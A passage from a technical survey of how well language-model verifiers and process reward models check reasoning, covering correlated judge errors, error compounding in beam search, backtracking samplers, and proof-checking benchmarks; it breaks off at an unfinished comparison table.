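where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. It can never exceed $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.56 even a thousand judges would count as fewer than two. (This describes how much averaging reduces random variation, not how accurate a vote will be.) The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an effective size of 2.2, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 items when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

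Using a verifier from a different model family removes some shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between frontier judges and small open ones, but the small judges made many more mistakes. A vote among six frontier and five open judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok.

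There is less evidence about finding errors in longer work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Together, one review by the model that had written the work and one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. The comparison is also hard to check because the records of the original model's reviews lack its raw output.

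### Rewording, new evidence and separate training

Asking the same model to check again with a reworded prompt mostly reduces random error. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K, and none raised accuracy above the original 91.5%. *SynthAVE* concludes that changing the prompt adds little compared with changing the model family. The medical-image method succeeded by changing what the model had to look at, not just the wording of the prompt.

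New evidence can expose a misconception even when the same model generates and verifies. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a verifier that compares several attempts and, where they disagree, looks up a source or redoes a calculation to settle the point. The generator may have had the same tools but not used them on the wrong claim. If every attempt makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a check, so the verifier also challenges claims that all the attempts share.

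Training a verifier separately can remove an error it shares with the generator if the labels come from a source that doesn't make that error. This is probably why the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels found far more flawed steps in solutions with correct answers than the PRM trained from the same base model on rollout labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a generator that tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them.

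Training alone doesn't guarantee independent errors. Hossain and colleagues trained three open models as judges with reinforcement learning, and the average correlation between their errors fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Their accuracy also barely changed, from 61.3% to 62.0%, so the result is weak evidence of what more effective training could do.

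## How errors compound in step-by-step search

Best-of-N spends as much computation on a solution that went wrong in its second line as on one that is still sound. A verifier that can score partial solutions lets a system drop the bad one early and spend the effort elsewhere. The standard method is step-level beam search, which works on several partial solutions at once:

1. The generator proposes $K$ first steps.
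2. The verifier scores every candidate.
3. The search keeps the $b$ candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The generator writes $K/b$ next steps for each survivor, which makes $K$ candidates again, and the search returns to step 2 until all $b$ solutions are complete.

With $K = 64$ and $b = 8$, each surviving partial solution gets eight continuations, and the search ends with eight complete solutions. A vote or a final score then picks one answer.

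A selection can keep a wrong step, which later steps then build on. It can also discard every valid path, meaning every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. Beam search can't recover from that because it never returns to discarded paths. If each selection keeps at least one valid path 95% of the time, and the selections are independent, all 20 selections in a 20-step solution succeed about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). To succeed 95% of the time overall, each selection would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

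### When the verifier is no better than the generator

Suppose the generator gets 10% of its steps wrong. The verifier accepts every correct step and catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones. The generator tries again whenever the verifier rejects a step, and later steps never repair an error. The chance that an accepted step is wrong is then

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-c)}.$$

| Wrong steps caught | Accepted steps that are wrong | 20-step solutions with an error |
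|---|---|---|
| None (no verifier) | 10% | 88% |
| 40% | 6.25% | 72% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 20% |

A verifier about as capable as the generator might catch only 40% of the errors because it makes many of the same mistakes. That would still raise the share of error-free solutions from 12% to 28%, while a verifier that catches 90% would raise it to 80%. Both verifiers require little extra sampling, since they reject fewer than one proposed step in ten.

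These figures use the same error rate for every step. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so at the same average error rate, more solutions would contain no errors. Some generators also notice and fix their own mistakes.

Beam search differs from this example in one important way. Instead of taking the first step that the verifier accepts, it compares many steps and takes the ones with the highest scores. Suppose that 8% of proposed steps are wrong and score below every correct step, while another 2% are wrong but so convincing that they score above every correct step. If the search keeps only the top candidate at each step, the results are:

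| Candidates per step | Chosen step is wrong | 20-step solutions with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 61% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 80% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 96% |

A second candidate helps because the verifier can reject the obvious errors. After that, each extra candidate mostly adds another chance that the verifier will choose a convincing error. With eight candidates, the search does worse than the generator alone, even though the verifier ranks four out of five wrong steps correctly. Best-of-N has the same weakness, but it selects only once per problem.

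### Search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested beam search under conditions close to the equal-capability case. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH, and trained two types of verifier from the generators' own weights: a value model that learned from final answers and a PRM that learned from Math-Shepherd rollout labels. When a search ended with $b$ complete solutions, they compared its coverage with that of $b$ independent samples.

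With one solution per problem, PRM-guided search beat plain sampling on GSM8K by over 20 percentage points, but by 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search lost even though it used more computation, since the generator wrote about eight candidate steps for each one the search kept.

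The next table shows search's coverage minus repeated sampling's coverage for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. MATH has five difficulty levels. For the "unfamiliar" rows, the training data excluded the tested level.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
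| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search lost the most coverage on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare and search was supposed to help most. This is partly because a single attempt often succeeds on easy problems, so 31 more attempts add little coverage for search to lose. Leaving a difficulty level out of training clearly hurt the value model at 32 solutions but made little difference to the PRM, which was already doing badly. Yu and colleagues suspect that noise and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data hurt the PRM.

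The results for 32 solutions don't show that search would return fewer correct answers, because accuracy after selecting one solution is usually well below coverage. Coverage matters most when an exact check, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct solution. Coverage also tends to be higher when solutions vary, and the final solutions of a beam search may share most of their early steps. With one solution, no selection is needed, so search's advantage there is a gain in accuracy.

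To see why searches failed, the team looked at value-model searches with 64 candidates and eight survivors. They ran 4 to 16 rollouts from each partial solution and counted it as valid if any reached the right answer. Selection caused between 77% and 89% of the failures, meaning that at some step the generator had proposed a valid path but the search kept none. In the rest, the generator had proposed no valid path at some step. The percentages for selection may be somewhat too high, since a rollout can reach the right answer despite a flawed step, and a verifier that discarded such a step was arguably correct.

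With eight survivors, proposing more candidates left coverage about the same or lowered it. Raising the number of first-step candidates to as many as 256 gave more problems a valid candidate, but the verifiers became only slightly better at keeping one, and sometimes became worse. Extra candidates may also bring in more convincing errors, which could explain this result.

Instead of always keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates, Yu and colleagues tried drawing eight at random, giving a candidate with score $v$ the weight $e^{v/T}$. This kept a valid path more often at every setting they tried, by 3 to 6 percentage points on MATH and 5 to 12 on the unfamiliar levels. At their highest setting, $T = 10$, a candidate with a score of 1 gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with a score of 0. So on these problems, eight candidates drawn almost at random were more likely to include a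 valid path than the eight the verifier scored highest. Random search might not solve more problems, though, because the team measured only single selections, and random draws also let in more bad steps.

Search also improved when the generator finished each partial solution once and the same verifier scored the finished version. Using that score alone worked better than mixing it with the original score. The verifier apparently judged complete solutions better than it predicted how incomplete ones would turn out.

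### Search when only one answer counts

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the accuracy of each method's final answers, averaged over 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered labels, as the verifier.

One of their methods, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), can return to earlier steps. It repeatedly picks a promising partial solution, adds a step and has the generator complete the rest. It then passes the completed solution's score back along the path, so later rounds favour branches whose completions scored well.

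| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens written, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 1 |
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 1 |
| Keep the best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Keep the best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Beam search with 4 survivors | 71.8–71.9% | about 2.5 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Coverage of 8 samples | 79.8% | 1 |

Neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8, but both used far more compute, about eleven times as much in the case of MCTS. The MCTS average includes one odd result, 31.7% on a set of science and mathematics questions where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would be slightly ahead, at 73.0% compared with 72.6%.

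Choosing among 20 next steps instead of six brought no improvement, although finding a higher-scoring step should make success more likely if the PRM's scores were accurate values. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling next steps until the expected rise in score no longer justifies sampling more, but it reached only 70.5% to 71.4%.

They attribute this to the PRM's scores being less reliable earlier in a solution. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, the source of the PRM's training problems, than on other problems. Beam search has to act on the early scores, while best-of-8 uses only the most reliable ones.

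Some of that decline would occur even with a perfect value model. Early in a solution, the outcome often depends on mistakes the generator has not yet made, so no score could predict it well. The PRM had also learned to predict whether steps are correct rather than how likely a solution is to succeed. Neither explanation makes the early scores more useful to a search that must use them to discard partial solutions.

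Scores for beam search also have to be comparable across very different solutions. The search ranks continuations of the same partial solution against each other and against separate lines of reasoning (*Linking Process to Outcome*, 2025). A verifier that usually picks the better of two continuations could still prefer a poor approach whose steps look tidy. *Linking Process to Outcome* trains its scores to act as a probability of reaching the right answer, and these scores gave the best beam-search results in most tests with generators of up to 8 billion parameters.

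Other recent tests also suggest that results depend heavily on how the verifier is trained. In *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), beam search became less accurate with more candidates under several existing verifiers. A verifier trained to score how useful a partial solution is in reaching the answer did better at every budget. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and found that a PRM trained on both step and outcome labels beat a value model by 4.9% with 12 continuations per survivor. A PRM trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse.

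Outside mathematics, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) had a language model score partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100. Beam search improved with a larger budget in every setting and usually beat answering directly. But Llama-3.1-8B did worse with search than without it on science questions, especially when the budget was small.

It is unclear how far the results from 7-billion-parameter models apply to much stronger ones. A stronger generator makes fewer errors per step, but it may also attempt much longer solutions. With an error rate of 0.5% per step, 63% of 200-step solutions would contain at least one error. But reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, so an early error does less damage. A search that discards partial solutions containing errors could therefore discard some that the generator would have fixed. Systems that check and revise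 whole proofs avoid this pruning.

### Small errors in the value of each step

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study mathematically how a verifier's errors add up over a long response. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the generator writes response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$ to prompt $x$, and let $\tau(x,y)$ be 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. (Their theory also allows partial credit.) The goal is to sample from

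$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \tau(x,y).$$

The goal is the distribution of responses that would remain if the generator wrote endless responses and someone deleted all the wrong ones. This is stricter than finding one correct answer, because the correct answers must also appear in the same relative proportions as in the generator's output.

In this notation, the value of a partial response is its expected final score:

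$$V^*(x, y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\tau(x, y_{1:H}) \mid y_{1:h}\right].$$

With exact values, a sampler can draw from $\pi^*$ simply by choosing each next step with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) \cdot V^*(x, y_{1:h})$, and it never needs to revise the response.

The paper's Example 3.1 shows both the benefit of exact values and the harm from slightly wrong ones. The generator writes a string of $H$ letters, choosing each letter from a, b and c with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no c. Only about one in 3,300 strings of 20 letters is correct. A partial string that contains a c has a value of 0, and adding a or b to a partial string without a c gives equal values. A sampler that uses exact values therefore writes a correct string on the first attempt, choosing a or b with equal probability at each position.

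Now suppose the verifier multiplies the value by $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is a. The sampler then writes a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of 1/2. Over $H$ letters, the expected number of a's rises by about $\varepsilon H/4$, while its standard deviation is only about $\sqrt{H}/2$. The bias is therefore about $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/2$ standard deviations and grows with the length of the string. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, is at least proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it reaches a constant.

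With an error of 10%, the distance between the two distributions is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters and about 0.98 for strings of 10,000 letters, where they barely overlap. Every string is still correct, because the verifier always gives c a value of 0, but the error distorts the mix of correct strings. This would matter to someone who wants varied software tests, but not to someone who needs only one correct answer.

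In a second example, the verifier's scores are accurate but arrive one step late. The generator writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the final score rises with the number of 1s, so the target distribution has a 1 in about 73% of positions. The verifier scores each new digit using the value from before that digit, so both candidates get the same score and the sampler still chooses 1 half the time. Something similar would happen if a verifier detected the bakery solution's bad subtraction only after the division that follows it. The late score couldn't help choose the subtraction, but a search could use it to go back.

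Beam search can fail even with exact values. In another of their examples, responses that start with 1 always earn a tiny reward. Responses that start with 0 earn full marks if their entire second half consists of 0s, and nothing otherwise. The generator is so unlikely to produce that second half that starting with 1 has twice the value of starting with 0. Partial responses that start with 1 eventually fill the whole beam unless it is enormous. A sampler that targets $\pi^*$ would start with 0 a third of the time and get full marks whenever it did. The example depends on partial credit. When answers are either right or wrong, a search that has exact values and considers every possible next step always succeeds if success is possible, because the best next step is never worth less than the current position.

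Errors in the values don't compound if the verifier's scores are the exact values for a slightly different target. The sampler then samples from that target, and the error doesn't grow with the length of the response. Implicit reward models, which compute scores from a model's own probabilities, have this consistency by design. A verifier with a separate scoring output generally doesn't, because its training doesn't force the score of a partial solution to match the average score of its continuations.

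### How backtracking corrects the errors

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB that takes advantage of such mismatches. It treats all possible partial responses as a tree and wanders through it at random, guided by approximate values $\hat V$. Half the time it stays where it is, a technical device that helps the walk settle down. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring point, with these weights:

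- back one step: $\hat V(x, y_{1:h})$;
- forward to a given next step $y_{h+1}$: $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1} \mid x, y_{1:h}) \cdot \hat V(x, y_{1:h+1})$.

Suppose the bad subtraction gets a score of 0.8, but the steps the generator would write next get an average score of 0.2. When the walk moves from the subtraction, it goes back with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the subtraction had scored 0.2, the two directions would be equally likely. An inflated score makes the walk more likely to enter a step, but also more likely to go back if the next steps score low.

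These effects cancel exactly. Each link in the tree has the same weight in both directions. That weight is the generator's probability of writing the partial response at the link's lower end, multiplied by that response's approximate value. In the long run, the walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response has only one link, and if its final score is exact, that link's weight is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\tau(x,y)$. Finished responses therefore appear in the proportions given by $\pi^*$, even if the values of partial responses contain errors. Those errors affect only how long the walk takes.

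The main theorem makes two assumptions. The scores of finished responses must be exact, and for every partial response the approximate value must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \le \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{V^*(x, y_{1:h})} \le 1+\varepsilon.$$

After a number of moves proportional to $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$, up to logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished response with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$. When it is, that response's distribution is within $\delta$ of $\pi^*$. Repeating the walk until it ends at a finished response takes roughly $H^3$ moves in total, whereas sampling whole responses until one is correct can take exponentially many attempts in $H$.

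Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. An exact final score requires a perfect verifier for finished answers. Such a verifier exists for checking that a string contains no c, but not for a mathematics problem whose answer nobody knows. The second assumption is hardest to satisfy when a mistake is convincing. If a partial solution has a 0.1% chance of success and the verifier scores it 0.5, then $1+\varepsilon$ is at least 500, and the factor $(1+\varepsilon)^4$ is over 60 billion. If the generator could never recover from a mistake, the true value of a partial solution containing one would be 0, and the verifier would have to score it exactly 0.

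A second theorem doesn't require exact final scores, and it requires the ratios $\hat V/V^*$ and $V^*/\hat V$ to be small only on average over partial responses drawn from $\pi^*$. The number of moves then grows as $H^5$, and the guarantee is weaker because VGB gives most responses at least a fraction of their probability under $\pi^*$, and that fraction shrinks as $1/H$. Best-of-N on several VGB responses can then find a good one if there is a way to recognise it. The condition on the average ratios still rules out many verifiers. If the generator succeeds 1% of the time and every partial response has some chance of success, the verifier's average score over the generator's own partial responses can't be much above 1%.

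The experiments are small. In the letter task with a trained value function, VGB stayed closer to $\pi^*$ than ordinary step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the string. On strings of balanced brackets, it balanced accuracy and variety well compared with two block-by-block methods. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote tests for a Python function, VGB's tests had more accurate proportions of short and long cases but were about equally good on the other two measures. These benefits mostly required more computation. None of the tasks was a mathematics problem like those used to test beam search. On those problems, MCTS, which also returns to earlier steps, did not beat best-of-8. But MCTS had to rely on the PRM to score finished solutions, whereas VGB's main theorem assumes those scores are exact.

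### Training a verifier that search can rely on

*Verify to Amplify* proves a more optimistic result for a search that never backtracks. It calls a generator $\alpha$-good for a problem if, after any correct partial solution it has written, its next step is correct with probability at least $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 50%, the generator might write a fully correct 20-step solution only once in a million attempts. With a perfect step verifier, it can retry each step until the verifier accepts it. If the system allows 12 proposals per step and answers "I don't know" when all 12 are rejected, it solves the problem about 99.5% of the time, using about 40 proposals on average.

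The verifier has to reject steps that are true but don't help solve the problem, like "36 × 5 = 180" in the bakery problem, or the search could fill up with them. The generator can be a group of models, as long as at least one is likely enough to find each next step. One model might handle the calculus in a problem and another the geometry, so together they could solve a problem that neither could solve alone.

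No learned verifier is perfect, so the theorem covers training as well:

1. The system attempts training problems, using its current verifier to accept or reject steps.
2. An expert checks the result. If the system finished a solution, the expert looks for a wrong step that the verifier accepted. If it gave up, the expert looks for the verifier's first mistake of either kind.
3. The verifier learns from the mistake, and the system moves on to the next problem.
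4. The system tests the successive versions of the verifier on new problems and picks one.

With high probability, the resulting system returns a wrong solution on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_s$ of new problems. It answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction $(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + \delta$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of problems for which the generators are good enough and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that training goes wrong. Both $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_c$ shrink with more training problems, and they depend on how many wrong steps the verifier accepts and how many correct steps it rejects while learning.

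Unlike the examples of Rohatgi and colleagues, this result assumes that the set of verifiers the system can learn includes one that is always right. Training can then keep removing errors, and $\varepsilon_s$ limits wrong solutions as a whole rather than wrong steps, so errors do not compound from step to step. Rohatgi and colleagues instead take a verifier with fixed errors and look for the best way to use it. The goals also differ, because *Verify to Amplify* requires only that the solution be correct, so a verifier that preferred a to b in the letter example would do no harm.

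It is hard to know whether a real network satisfies this assumption. A verifier trained from the generator's weights may start with the same misconceptions. The theorem applies only if the network can represent a verifier without any of them, the expert does not share them, and the learning algorithm has a proven limit on its mistakes. Ordinary neural network training has no such proven limit.

The theorem also requires the expert to judge partial solutions that the system reached under its own imperfect verifier. *Verify to Amplify* proves that recordings of a generator guided by a perfect verifier cannot fully replace these judgments. In its counterexample, the generator behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, then starts proposing one particular wrong step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so the recordings almost never contain the wrong one. A verifier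 trained on $m$ recordings then either rejects correct steps at a rate that doesn't shrink with more data, or accepts wrong ones at a rate of about $d/m$, where $d$ measures how complex the set of possible verifiers is. Training on the system's own attempts lowers the second rate to about $1/m$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $m = 100{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that rate falls from 1% to 0.001%.

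Most of the PRMs in these experiments learned from solutions that a generator had written without any search. During a search, they score a different mix of partial solutions, with many more of the wrong steps that they overrate. Lightman and colleagues had people label convincing wrong solutions, which came closer to what the theorem requires, but these were complete samples and not solutions that had survived a search.

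## Checking a stronger model with a weaker verifier

As a generator improves, it makes different mistakes, and the verifier may accept a larger share of them. If the verifier's true and false positive rates stayed the same, checking a stronger model would be easy, because precision rises with the share of solutions that are correct.

### Better generators make less obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions on mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about short texts. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict, without seeing the answer key. To compare generators on the same problems, the team measured TPR only on problems that every generator had solved at least once in 64 attempts, and FPR only on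 problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

The share of correct answers that the verifiers accepted (TPR) was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators, but the share of wrong answers they accepted (FPR) rose much more as the generators got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in all three subject areas.

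Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers in both cases. If a generator is right half the time and the verifier accepts 32% of its wrong answers, filtering would raise accuracy to 75%. If a stronger generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 83% of its wrong answers, filtering would raise accuracy only to 82%. The gap between the two generators would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 7.

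Zhou and colleagues found that filtering with GPT-4o as the verifier narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, it cut Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Across all the problems in a subject area, it typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap.

They attribute the rising FPR to a decline in surface-level errors. They used GPT-4.1-mini to search wrong answers for contradictions, basic calculation or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. It found fewer of these in answers from stronger generators. In the cases they examined by hand, strong generators sometimes overlooked something early and then reasoned consistently from there. The bakery solution is easy to reject because 96 − 36 is not 50. If the generator had instead misread the bag size as 6, every calculation would be right, and the verifier would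 have to check the question to find the mistake.

This explanation is plausible, but errors in the answer key could also produce part of the trend. If the key is wrong, every generator is marked wrong on that problem, so the problem stays in the FPR comparison. A strong generator will often give the true answer, and a verifier's acceptance of it is counted as a false positive, while a weak generator is more likely to be actually wrong. Bad keys seem unlikely to account for a rise from 32% to 83%, but they would matter most for the strongest generators.

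### When a stronger verifier stops helping

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the problems by difficulty, using the average success rate of all 15 models. Verifiers accepted more correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones, while the false positive rate showed no clear trend. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a mistake in their own solution led them to reject a correct answer. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39% of its critiques contained such a mistake.

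This method can do worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, is 25%, whereas random verdicts would give 50%. On the hardest reasoning questions, the verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below 50%.

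On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging answers to them. On hard problems, this benefit levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged answers with a balanced accuracy of around 70%. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points. Apparently, a verifier that can find the right answer may still accept a convincing argument for a wrong one.

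Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier made the least difference on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators. In those cases neither verifier helped much, and with strong generators the largest gain was about ten percentage points. A better verifier might still help, since GPT-4o is far behind the best models of 2026. The false positive rate also rose as generators got stronger for two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

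### Proofs by frontier models

Final answers are a limited test of whether a verifier has followed an argument. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded every step of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Grading and reviewing them took over 500 hours, with the first grading averaging 90 minutes per solution. The experts marked 58% of the 1,860 steps correct, counting any step that relied on an earlier error as wrong.

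The team tested 23 language models and six PRMs as verifiers. These are the step-level results for some of the language models, including two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% |
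| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 97% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% |

Nearly all the difference is in the FPR. The weakest verifiers simply approve almost every step.

The same models scored much higher on ProcessBench, where most problems have a single final answer and weaker models wrote the solutions. The F1 score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify for the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM, and from 58.0 to 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. A verifier that succeeded on half of the correct solutions and half of the flawed ones would score 50.

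The verifiers may have accepted some of the steps because their standards differed from the experts'. The experts failed steps that lacked sufficient justification, while the verifiers' instructions mentioned only correctness and consistency with earlier steps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an identity held for every input but proved it for only one, and an open 36-billion-parameter verifier accepted the step without mentioning the gap. That gap is a real error, but a verifier that hasn't been instructed to be strict might reasonably accept a true statement with a missing explanation.

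All three generators also acted as verifiers. Each caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 missed most of the errors in the two stronger models' work. Human experts supplied the labels, so a faulty answer key can't explain the pattern, but three generators are too few to establish a trend.

Pandit and colleagues also found that, for most problems, each of these models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. This gives only limited grounds for optimism, because a model that approved all its steps without checking them would judge the same share correctly as it had written correctly.

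Better evidence comes from judging whole solutions, where a solution is rejected if any step is rejected. gpt-oss-20B accepted 90% of the correct solutions and rejected 77% of the flawed ones, even though much stronger models had written most of them. But it often rejected flawed solutions for the wrong reason, and correctly identified the first wrong step in only 42% of them. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions and correctly identified the first wrong step in 68%.

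Letting a verifier reason for longer helped considerably. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the step-level F1 score of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 short checks by gpt-oss-20B didn't meaningfully improve results. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so several hurried checks can't replace a careful one. Voting would also fail to help if most of the checks made the same mistakes.

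### Good proof writers can be poor proof checkers

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested newer models on undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. Experts judged 888 proofs written by various language models, looking for errors that invalidated the argument and ignoring slips that were easy to repair. Each verifier was scored twice, once on its verdict alone and once on whether its explanation also agreed with the experts.

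| Verifier | Score for writing undergraduate proofs | TPR | FPR | F1, verdict only | F1, verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 79% | 27% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96% | 62% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78% | 29% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94% | 51% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 83% | 33% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
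| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95% | 61% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

The best verifiers mostly scored between 60 and 65 when their explanations counted. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored about 11 points higher on verdicts alone, because both often rejected a flawed proof without identifying the flaw.

Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the best proof writers but accepted about as many flawed proofs as gpt-oss-120b, which could write very few valid ones. GLM-5.2 was worse than Claude at writing proofs but much better at catching errors. On the 31 doctoral-level problems used for both tasks, a model's score for writing proofs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its ability to reject flawed proofs, but only 0.21 with its overall F1 score. The second correlation is lower because some strong writers also rejected many valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in objecting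 to a conventional omission.

These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues had a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, judge each candidate proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied, which removed most of the obvious cases.

They also trained the same model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. On 94 proofs held out from training, its verdict-only F1 rose from 61.5 to 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Before this training, Intern-S2-Preview scored only 27.0 for writing undergraduate proofs, so a model can apparently learn to check work it would struggle to produce. But the training data included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the verifier would do as well on new problems.

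Requiring eight separate checks to all approve a proof raised the F1 score to 82.1. The share of flawed proofs accepted (the false positive rate) fell from 23% to 15%, while the share of correct proofs accepted (the true positive rate) fell by two points. Eight independent checks would have caught practically every flawed proof, so these checks must often have missed the same ones.

### How far behind are smaller verifiers?

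*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., April 2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion. It compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters on olympiad proofs written by language models and graded by people. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to 25% less consistent, meaning they gave the same verdict less often when they judged a proof three times.

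This seems to conflict with the other two benchmarks, but much of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. A low TPR or true negative rate pulls F1 down much more sharply than balanced accuracy. Putting the results on the same scale gives similar gaps:

| Test | Verifiers compared | Balanced accuracy | Gap | Gap in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
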